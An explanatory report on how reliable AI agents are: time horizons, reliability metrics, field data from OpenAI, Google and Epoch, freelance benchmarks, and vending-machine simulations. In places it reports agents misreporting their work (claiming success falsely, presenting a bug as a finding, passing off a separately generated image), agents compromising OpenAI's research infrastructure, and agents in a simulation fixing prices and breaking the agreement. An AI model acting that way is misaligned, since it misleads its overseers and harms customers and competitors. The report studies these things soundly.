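An operator who needs an agent to succeed 98% or 99% of the time would like to know how long a task it can do that reliably. METR doesn't publish that figure, so people have tried to calculate it from the 50% horizon.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest way to do it. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting in minutes of human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon h as its half-life:

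$$p = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h}, \qquad t_p = h\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, is about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

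We would expect a constant failure rate if a long task were a chain of subtasks, failing any one of them meant failing the whole task, and agents rarely recovered from mistakes. Ord judged that this curve fitted METR's first data about as well as the logistic curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's figure of 15. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the graph combined people of different ability.

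The two curves differ widely at high success rates. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at 63 minutes. The March 2026 correction changed these to about 12 hours and 70 minutes. The table shows what each curve implies.

| Opus 4.6 data | Success rate | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 80% | 4.7 hours | 63 minutes |
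| Before the correction | 99% | 13 minutes | 9 seconds |
| After the correction | 80% | 3.9 hours | 70 minutes |
| After the correction | 99% | 10 minutes | 19 seconds |

On the corrected data, the two 99% figures differ by a factor of more than 30. The correction lowered one and doubled the other, though the model had not changed.

At 80% there is some reason to prefer the logistic curve. The other curves in Barry's reanalysis for METR (2026) at most doubled its estimate. For Opus 4.6, that would be less than two and a half hours, well short of the 3.9 hours that a constant rate predicts.

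But both 99% figures are extrapolations into a region where METR has little data, and the logistic one depends on a handful of failures at trivial tasks. When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the 99% horizon rose from 19 seconds to around four minutes.

An agent may have no 99% horizon. Barry mentions research suggesting that people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks. If an agent fails at just over 1% of tasks however short they are, no task is short enough for 99% reliability. Kwa also points out that if 2% of a benchmark's tasks were broken, every model would seem to have a 99% horizon of zero.

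He estimates that measuring the figure properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with far less than 1% of them mislabelled. A simple calculation gives a similar number. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 300 tasks, so a perfect score on fewer tasks can't rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence. METR's set has only 228 tasks across all lengths.

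### Whether the risk rises or falls during a task

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the assumption that an agent's risk of failure is constant. He accepted a reanalysis that used a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter for how the risk changes over time. For every model, the best fit was a risk that falls as the task goes on. This would help an operator, who could watch the start of a job and then leave. However, an agent whose failures come early is less reliable on short tasks than its half-life suggests.

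Ord also reported that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve, although the two fit the data about equally well. He called horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

However, the fall in risk may be an illusion, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote in 2025. An agent's jobs might be half easy, with a 1% chance of failure in each hour, and half hard, with a 50% chance. The hourly risk on any single job would never change. Yet about a quarter of all jobs would fail in the first hour, and fewer than 3% of those still running after five hours would fail in the sixth, because almost all the hard ones would already have failed. A horizon curve therefore can't show whether the risk on a single job falls, but repeated runs can help.

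If an agent's risk of failing stays constant throughout a task, it is as likely to do a one-hour job correctly twice as a two-hour job once. So the share of tasks on which two runs both succeed should match the success rate of single runs on tasks twice as long. If pairs of runs succeed more often than that, the risk rises as a task goes on.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* applied this test to METR's data and found no sign of a falling risk for any model. For all five leading models in the older task set, it found evidence against both a falling and a constant risk. The results for the newer set are less clear. None of the ten leading models showed a rising risk when the analysis included only tasks that people had actually timed. A rise may also appear because a task that takes a person twice as long can be more than twice as hard for an agent. Only an experiment that runs the same task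 at several lengths could distinguish this from a risk that really does rise during a task.

The mug designer can't yet assume that an agent that has worked well for three hours will be safe for a fourth. Self-conditioning could make the agent less reliable as it continues, at least if its model doesn't reason before acting. If the agent's notes already contain errors, restarting it from records she has checked may be safer than letting it carry on.

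### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

A success rate leaves out much of what an operator needs to know. Two agents can both succeed at 80% of tasks, even though one always fails the same fifth and the other fails at random. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton drew on aviation, nuclear power and car-making to divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They defined 12 measures and applied them to 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026.

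The researchers tested the models on two benchmarks. In GAIA, a general assistant does 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. The researchers used only the 26 τ-bench tasks with verified answers. Each model did every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made a fifth of tool calls fail.

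Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. The individual measures moved very unevenly:

- Models remained inconsistent, often failing on a second try at tasks they had already solved. Smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models know more ways to attempt a task.
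- Most models coped well with broken tools and rearranged data. Rewording a request, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", troubled many of them more.
- The newest models broke far fewer rules. Among the violations that remained, wrong charges and refunds were the most common, and a shop would care about those most.

The low consistency seems to conflict with the METR data, where repeated runs usually agreed. Most of the difference probably comes from the tasks. METR's tasks range from trivial to nearly impossible, and agents consistently pass the easiest and fail the hardest. Customer service requests are closer to the middle of that range.

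The consistency score can also understate progress. For each task, the score is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate over the five runs. An agent that fails all five runs gets a perfect 1, and one that succeeds in three of the five gets 0.04. A model's score can therefore fall when it starts to solve hard tasks. Inconsistency is still a problem for anyone who leaves such an agent unattended, but agents may have become more dependable on the jobs they do well even though the score stayed flat over two years. Twenty-six airline tasks and one scaffolding per benchmark are also a narrow base of evidence.

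Predictability may matter most for unattended work, because an agent that can identify its likely mistakes can refer them to a person. Suppose the mug agent gets 90 orders in 100 right, which is below the designer's 98% requirement. If it refers 20 doubtful orders to her, and those include nine of its ten mistakes, then 79 of the 80 orders it places alone are correct, or almost 99%. That meets her requirement, and she reads only a fifth of the orders.

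Rabanser and colleagues measured this by asking each agent, after it finished, how confident it was. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that their reported confidence is closer to how often they are right. But an agent that was right on 90% of orders and reported 90% confidence on every one would be perfectly calibrated and still wouldn't help the designer decide which orders to check. She also needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the latest models.

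### Whether high reliability will follow the same trend

METR expects the true horizon at higher success rates to grow at a similar rate to its 50% horizon, because the 80% horizon has done so. In the 2025 data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days. This is METR's response to people who worry that the 50% horizon is a poor guide to dependable work.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR calculates both horizons from the same fitted curve. Barry's reanalysis for METR offers better support. When he gave every model's curve the same slope, the fit predicted results on unseen tasks better than any alternative he tried. If all models share a slope, their horizons at every success rate grow at the same pace. But individual models can depart from this pattern. Ord was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an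 average 80% horizon.

Even if METR is right, agents would become highly reliable at tasks of a given length only years after they could complete half of them. With METR's doubling time of 131 days, a constant failure rate implies that the 99% horizon reaches any given length a little over two years after the 50% horizon does. The logistic curve for Opus 4.6 implies a gap of about four years. Agents had an even chance at a 12-hour software task in early 2026, so their successors could do it 99% of the time in about 2028 or 2030, depending on the curve, if growth continued at that rate and the curve held that far beyond the data.

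Kwa warns that halving the number of interventions an agent needs is likely to save its operator less than half the work. The remaining failures are more complicated, so each intervention will probably take more work.

### A trial on the operator's own jobs

An operator can test the agent on her own work without waiting for a published 99% horizon. She can check every job for a while and count the failures. To show with 95% confidence that the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, she needs about 150 jobs in a row without a failure. If one job fails, she needs about 235 jobs in total.

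The mug shop might handle 150 refund requests in a few months, and most mistakes on those are cheap. It places only 100 stock orders a year, so the designer would have to check them for a year and a half to get as much evidence about the decisions that could ruin her. Operators can usually prove an agent reliable at frequent, minor jobs long before they can prove it reliable at rare ones where mistakes are expensive.

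The count is also valid only for conditions like those of the trial. If all 150 refunds came from a quiet spring, they are weak evidence of how the agent will perform in the week before Christmas. Kwa makes the same point about benchmarks whose tasks are too similar to include the one the agent would fail. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time, since databases, tools and data formats change after an agent is deployed. If the developer replaces the underlying model, the designer has to start the count again.

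## Checking test scores against everyday work

The largest records of agents doing real work come from the companies that develop them. Staff at OpenAI and Google routinely give agents work, and in autumn 2026 both companies reported how often the agents completed it without help. The results look much worse than the same models' test scores. Some of that gap is real, but some comes from differences in what people counted.

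Suppose a software firm advertises that the mug agent scored 90% on a test of shopkeeping, but the agent finishes only half the jobs the designer gives it. Both figures can be right. The firm chose tasks with clear instructions and had a program mark the results. The designer gives the agent whatever problem she has that day, and counts a job as done if nobody complains. The agent also did the firm's test without help, whereas the designer sometimes corrects it halfway through a job and still records a success. We can compare the two figures only if we know who chose the tasks, who judged success and how much help the agent received.

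### OpenAI's count of delegated research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers tasks that the company's researchers delegated to agents. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. They were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so the average would mislead an operator about both.

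OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title, had described how the company measures success. An AI agent classified tasks as successes or failures where it could find evidence of the outcome. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with uncertain outcomes.

If the November figures come from the same method, those omissions matter. Suppose the classifier could not determine the outcome of 30% of tasks, and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The missing tasks are probably the hardest to check, so a record of real work can favour checkable tasks, just as a benchmark can.

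An AI judge may also believe another agent's false claim of success. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could discover a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Owen and Bye subtitled their summary "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Their result is also a reason not to treat 46% of tasks as 46% of research, since an agent doing a whole project must choose the right tasks as well as finish them.

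### How delegation can distort a trend

An agent's success rate can rise because people change what they delegate to it. Suppose that in spring the mug designer gives her agent equal numbers of refunds and supplier disputes. It handles 90% of the refunds and 30% of the disputes correctly, which is 60% overall. By autumn she has learned what it does well, and nine in ten of the jobs she gives it are refunds. Its success rate rises to 84%, although it is no better at either task.

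OpenAI's researchers changed what they delegated to agents. According to the September report, every category of agent work grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, where agents later did well. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August, and $2,400 a day according to the November report. Many of the later jobs may therefore be ones that nobody would have given to an agent in March.

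A change in the mix of work is unlikely to explain the whole increase. If agents had been as good at each kind of work in March as they were in October, their March average would have been at least as high as their lowest October rate for any kind of work. If that lowest rate was the 25% for serving code, then a March average of 23% means that agents improved at something, or that the tasks within each kind became easier.

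Delegation can also hide progress, because researchers who come to trust agents give them harder jobs. In September OpenAI noted that researchers were handing over longer and more high-level tasks. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because two three-hour jobs can differ greatly in difficulty. Working conditions also changed. After OpenAI discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. The true improvement between March and October could therefore be larger or smaller than the reported one.

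An operator can correct for changes in the mix of jobs by using the same proportions for every period. In the example, the designer would calculate separate success rates for refunds and disputes in each season, then combine them in spring's proportions. She would get 60% for both spring and autumn. She could also keep a sample of old jobs and give the same ones to each new model.

### Code changes at Google and staff work at Epoch

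Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) states that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company also found no significant end-to-end speedup in its AI research.

The 88% is the share of Google's code changes that a person steered or contributed to, not a failure rate. The remaining 12% is not comparable to OpenAI's 46%, because Google counted code changes, while OpenAI counted tasks of a known length that someone had chosen to give to an agent. "Steer or contribute" could also cover anything from one sentence of guidance to writing half the code. The 88% is more useful as evidence about oversight, because it means a person had some occasion to notice a mistake in nearly nine out of ten changes.

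Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested agents on its own staff's jobs. The October round gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that Epoch marked the results against the requirements it would set for an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

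Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it, despite the score of 65%. Missed requirements add up, as errors over many steps do. An agent that meets each of ten requirements with an independent probability of 65% meets all ten about 1% of the time. It would need about 93% on each to have an even chance of meeting them all.

Some of the mistakes would also be hard for an operator to catch. In one trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers too low, and 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report would have passed this work.

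Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard.

That result is weaker evidence about the share of Epoch's work that AI can do than it may seem. Before the October round, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. If an organisation drops tasks once a model can do them, models will keep failing the test however much work they take over. Eleven tasks from one research organisation are also a small sample, weighted toward writing and judgement.

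The table sets these sources beside METR's horizons.

| Evidence | Who chose the tasks | Who judged success | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Test designers | Mostly automatic scorers | None |
| OpenAI, November | Researchers, from their own work | An AI classifier, if the September method still applied | None in the 46% |
| *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* | Google staff, in the course of their work | Nobody, as the figure counts human involvement | Some in 88% of code changes |
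| Hong and colleagues | Epoch, from its regular work | Epoch, by its standard for employees | None |

### How large the gap is

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He compared the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time at OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmark scores imply for the same models. The benchmark figure was 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. An extrapolation for the strongest models on 1 September gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies that the companies' figures were about 12 and 9 minutes.

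Naam thinks that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to mark them, and that real work is messier. He does not blame the forecasters, since they had no data from real work at the time. He answers several objections from critics in an addendum to the essay.

One objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible, such as reproducing a result from data that a colleague has deleted. Such tasks shorten an 80% horizon, much as broken benchmark tasks shorten a 99% one. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. For an agent whose success falls with task length as gradually as Claude Opus 4.6's did in METR's tests, this would cut the measured horizon to about a third of what it would be if every task were possible.

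But impossible tasks probably don't explain the whole gap. Naam's ratio of 33 implies that OpenAI's models have an 80% horizon of six or seven hours on benchmarks. They should complete more than 80% of tasks that take two to four hours, but they completed 46%. To explain that shortfall, more than 42% of those tasks would have to be impossible. At most 21% of the jobs monitoring training runs can be impossible, because agents completed 79% of them.

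Comparing the figures at 50% success helps because impossible tasks matter less there. With a curve like Opus 4.6's, OpenAI's 46% implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, or about three if a tenth of the tasks are impossible. The newest estimates from METR's tests put the best models' horizon at about a working week. That is still more than ten times as long, although METR's figure depends mostly on estimates of how long the tasks take people.

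Another objection is that Naam's conversion of benchmark scores into hours may be inaccurate. He starts with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, and relates it to METR's hours. Because horizons grow exponentially, a small error in the index can become a large error in hours. METR's own results, which allow a rough check, give Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in early 2026. If the best horizon doubled every 3.6 months after that, it would have reached four or five hours by September, about a sixth of the 26.7 hours in Naam's comparison. The ratio to OpenAI's 12 minutes would then be about 22 instead of 133. The conversion may well exaggerate the largest ratios, but a large gap remains without it.

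Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead, so that data from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best agents can do. This could affect the ratios of 133 and 177, but not those of 33 and 41, which compare each company's agents with tests of its own models. The companies' best public models also differed little. Mantell and Stewart reported in October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 were tied on Epoch's index, just behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

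Anthropic may still get more out of its agents. METR investigated how much they speed up the company's research. Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, based on the public version of METR's report, that progress there is already at least twice as fast as before AI contributed much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. The report attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the share falls below half after allowing for the extra computing power that Anthropic gave its researchers. These figures measure research speed, not the share of tasks that agents finish alone. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, so the objection about Anthropic is hard to test.

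Part of the gap may come from how people estimate the length of a task. METR times professionals who are new to a project. Kwa and colleagues' 2025 METR paper found that such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code, a task it counts as three hours could take one of METR's contractors two days or more. That difference alone could account for much of the gap. If so, an operator should expect an agent's horizon to be much shorter when measured in her own working time.

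Naam also argues that agents are improving more slowly in practice than on tests. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far less between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. A constant share of impossible tasks could not explain this, because it would shorten every month's horizon by the same factor. However, the rise from 23% to 46% is also consistent with faster growth. If success falls with task length as gradually as in METR's results for Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew almost sixfold in seven months, faster than METR's trend. If agents instead fail at a constant rate throughout a task, it didn't quite double. The evidence that agents do worse in practice than on tests is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the gap is growing.

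### How closely people supervise agents

Success rates are hard to interpret without knowing how much people helped. OpenAI reported in September that, among tasks it estimated would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of agents' successes over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. Fortune (2026) mistakenly described the hours as the time agents took. If, for example, agents finished 60% of such tasks and half of those successes involved help, they finished only 30% alone.

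Even the unaided figure may be too low or too high. A researcher who steps in after ten minutes won't find out whether the agent would have corrected itself, and she may have stepped in because she changed her mind about what she wanted. An agent that nobody interrupts may be doing well, or nobody may be watching it.

As people run more agents, each agent gets less human attention. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, so even if its researchers had done nothing but watch agents, each hour of agent work would have received about 19 minutes of attention. Use is also very uneven. The heaviest tenth of users each spent more than $7,000 a day at list prices in August, more than ten times the median, and Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half...*, puts the top figure in November at $23,000.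 Supervision is probably thinnest among these users, who also contribute a large share of the work.

Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy found that experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. It also measured how long Claude Code works before it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. So most use was closely attended, and long unattended runs were rare. These figures are elapsed time, whereas METR horizons are measured in human working time.

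Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The two changes are more convincing together than alone, because people can raise an agent's success rate by helping it more or reduce interventions by paying less attention, but neither would produce both results. A shift toward easier tasks could produce both, so the same check on the mix of work applies here.

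### Reconciling a high test score with a low field score

An operator whose agent does much worse at work than on a test can look for the reason in her own records:

1. Compare the same model at the same success rate, and find out whose working time each source used to measure the length of a task.
2. Check a sample of the recorded successes as well as the failures. Correcting only the failures can only push the score up.
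3. Separate the jobs that the agent finished alone from those where someone helped.
4. Set aside the jobs that a competent person could not have done either.
5. Give the agent the remaining failed jobs again, with any information that it lacked the first time.
6. Calculate the success rate for each kind of job, and compare it with the test only where the test covered that kind.

Suppose the mug designer does this with 40 jobs, 20 of which she had recorded as successes. Two of the successes were refunds for the wrong amount, and she had helped with three others, which leaves 15. Of the 20 failures, four were impossible, such as tracing a parcel the courier had no record of. The agent completes another six once she tells it about a returns policy she had never written down. It has now done 21 of the 36 possible jobs alone, or 58%. This includes 18 of 20 refunds and three of 16 supplier disputes.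 The advertised score of 90% came from a test that consisted mostly of refunds, and her agent matches that score on refunds.

The figure she should use depends on her decision. If she changes nothing and leaves the agent alone tomorrow, she should expect it to finish 15 jobs in 40, because customers will keep sending impossible requests and her policies will still be missing from its notes. If she writes the policies down and handles the disputes herself, she can expect a rate closer to 90%. Twenty refunds is a small sample, though, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

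## Testing agents on freelance jobs and simulated businesses

Researchers test agents' earning power in two main ways. Nobody pays the agent in either test, and a dollar of reported earnings means something different in each. In a freelance test, an agent attempts a job that a person was once paid to do. If judges accept the result, the researchers credit the agent with the price of the person's work. In a business simulation, an agent buys and sells goods in an invented market, and its earnings are the balance of an invented bank account.

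### 240 projects worth $143,991

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects. It comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. The researchers hired freelancers on the job platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They added some projects from elsewhere and kept 240 in all, covering 23 categories of work such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Each project has a client's brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's finished version. By the professionals' own reports, the projects took more than 6,000 hours and cost $143,991 in total. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

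The agent receives the brief and the files and hands in its work. Three people then compare it with the professional's work, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Individual judges agreed 94% of the time, but almost all the work was bad enough to reject, and two judges who each accepted a random 3% of it would agree just as often. The researchers also audited everything the judges had marked as a success, which is a better safeguard than the agreement rate.

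In October 2025 the judges accepted the best agent's work on six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. That agent was Manus. Across all the agents, the judges found poor quality in 46% of submissions, missing parts in 36%, corrupted or unusable files in 18% and inconsistencies in 15%. Some submissions had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one picture to the next. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, writing and charts for the web. They included logos and advertisements, so the mug designer might have got something usable from an agent even then.

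Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised the best rate to 15.8% by July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives the top rate as 16.1%. The lower figure would fit 38 passes out of all 240 projects, and the higher one would fit 37 out of the 230 that the researchers keep private. The gap between them is smaller than the uncertainty due to chance, since with 240 projects the true rate for similar work could be anywhere from about 12% to 21%.

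Some of the rise comes from a better setup. The 2026 agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. The Center for AI Safety found this critic especially useful because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. An operator could use the same setup, so 15.8% is a fair measure of what an agent could do in mid-2026. However, the comparison with October 2025 overstates how much the models themselves improved.

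Even Fable 5 fails about five projects in six, and project length doesn't explain the failures. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took more human hours. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon on software tasks at about 12 hours, slightly longer than the median project here, yet the model passed only 4.2% of the projects. The agents still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly, but they finish in minutes some programming jobs that would take a person hours. A time horizon measured on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to which freelance jobs an agent can do.

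### When a program decides what the work is worth

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept them. The researchers tuned it until it accepted about 3% of older models' work, as human judges had. When they tried it on two newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human judges accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. It ranked the models correctly but overstated their success by a factor of two to three.

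In one project, for example, the client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, misshapen model and an attractive picture that it had made separately with an image generator. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look at it, and agents are still bad at using such software.

The same weakness affects any earnings figure that depends on an automated grade. ClawWork, an open-source project that a University of Hong Kong laboratory released in 2026, advertised that an agent had earned more than $10,000 in a few hours. No client had paid the agent, so the figure is best read as a test score expressed in dollars. A language model scored each piece of work, and the software multiplied that score by the estimated hours a professional would need and by a typical wage for the occupation. If the model's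 scores are twice as high as a client's would be, the reported earnings are also twice as high.

### The expected fee for one attempt

Suppose the mug designer hires her agent out for freelance work in quiet months. The average price of a project in the index is $143,991 divided by 240, or about $600. (The paper itself gives a mean of $633, which doesn't quite match its total.) If the agent succeeds 15.8% of the time, its expected fee per attempt is

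$$0.158 \times \$600 \approx \$95$$

This assumes that the agent is as likely to succeed at an expensive job as at a cheap one, which was not true of the 2025 agents. Manus succeeded on 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money ($1,720), because its six successes were worth $287 on average. The other agents' successes were also worth less than the average project. If its successes were worth $287 on average, an agent that succeeds 15.8% of the time would earn an average of $45 per attempt. Newer agents may earn more, since their success rate no longer falls as projects get longer, and longer jobs usually cost more. An estimate between $45 and $95 per attempt seems reasonable.

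It also assumes that clients would keep paying the old prices. A client who paid $200 for a logo when only a person could draw one has no reason to pay that much once several sellers have agents that can do it for $5 of computing. Mazeika and colleagues measure this effect as autoflation, the percentage fall in the cost of the whole set of projects if clients always choose the cheapest acceptable version. If an agent does a $200 job acceptably for $20, the client could save $180. As agents improve, much of the value they create may go to clients, so an agent's income could fall even as its automation rate rises.

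The $95 also assumes that every attempt has a paying client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests for Epoch AI. They expect progress on such tests to go along with gains in real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not mean that AI could do all the work of a profession. In the index, the freelancer who did the job also supplied the brief and the files, which ensured that nothing essential was missing. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team. A working freelancer also has to find the client, agree a price, work out what the client wants and make changes if the client dislikes the first version.

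### A simulated year with a vending machine

Business simulations include some of this missing work, such as finding suppliers, bargaining and setting prices. Andon Labs, the company behind Andon Market, runs the best-known one, which Backlund and Petersson introduced in *Vending-Bench* (2025). They reasoned that because each part of running a vending machine is easy, a failure over many months would show that an agent had lost track of what it was doing. Every model they tried had runs that failed. Agents misread delivery dates, forgot orders or got stuck in loops of irrelevant messages, and they rarely recovered. The failures didn't coincide with the moment when an agent's memory filled up, so more memory alone would not have prevented them. The best current models work steadily through the whole simulated year, so these breakdowns are now mainly of historical interest.

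Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version. The agent starts with $500, an email account and a vending machine in San Francisco, for which it owes $2 a day. It searches the internet for wholesalers and asks them for prices. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try to switch the goods after agreeing a deal, and honest suppliers expect to haggle. The agent orders drinks and snacks to a storeroom, stocks the machine and sets its prices. Deliveries can be late, and suppliers can go out of business. Simulated customers' purchases depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Card payments reach the agent's account within a day, but it has to collect the cash itself. Unhappy customers may write at any time to demand refunds.

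The daily fee comes to $730 over the year, which is more than the agent's starting money. An agent that sold nothing would run out of money after 250 days, and the run ends early if an agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. Otherwise the run lasts a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the money in the agent's account at the end. Unsold stock counts for nothing, so an agent should let its stock run down in the last few weeks, although a shop that was staying open would need to restock.

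Andon Labs averages each model's score over five runs, or six in its September 2026 tests. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, finished with $8,018 on average. In September, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a short guide to the test, reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000. Andon Labs calculated this figure rather than having a person play the game. Opus 4.6 made about an eighth of that amount and GPT-6 Astra about a quarter. Andon Labs finds that the record has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate it would take almost five more years to reach $63,000, but a linear trend over a short period is a weak basis for a forecast.

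A model's general ability doesn't predict its score very well. Claude Fable 5.1, which was close to the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities in October, made only $5,422. Its predecessor, Fable 5, holds the best published rate on freelance projects but did worse than the older Opus 4.7 at running the machine. Opus 4.8 also did worse than Opus 4.7, which at first made the Andon Labs team suspect that their test was faulty. AI Engineer's *Vending-Bench* (2026) summarises a talk in which Petersson said that Anthropic had removed a part of Opus 4.8's training that was meant to develop business skills. If that explains the drop, running a business well depends on specific training, and an operator can't assume that the newest model will do it best.

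A final balance also doesn't show where the money came from. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several newer simulations, including one of a supermarket and one of up to four online stores that share a warehouse. Some of them trace gains and losses to particular decisions. This would be more useful to the mug designer than a ranking, because she could see whether an agent made its money by buying well or by refusing refunds.

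### Price-fixing and broken agreements

In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other, trade goods and send money. Each agent's score is still its own balance. In July 2026 Andon Labs put Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in a game set on a simulated tourist street in San Francisco. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Sizov, 2026) retells TechCrunch's report on the game in Ukrainian. The agents used human names and knew that their rivals were AI models, but not which ones. They could complain to a management address, which always replied that it might or might not act, but it never acted.

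All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but decided not to report it, reasoning that Sol had competed rather than committed fraud. When Opus matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to management and demanded that Opus be punished.

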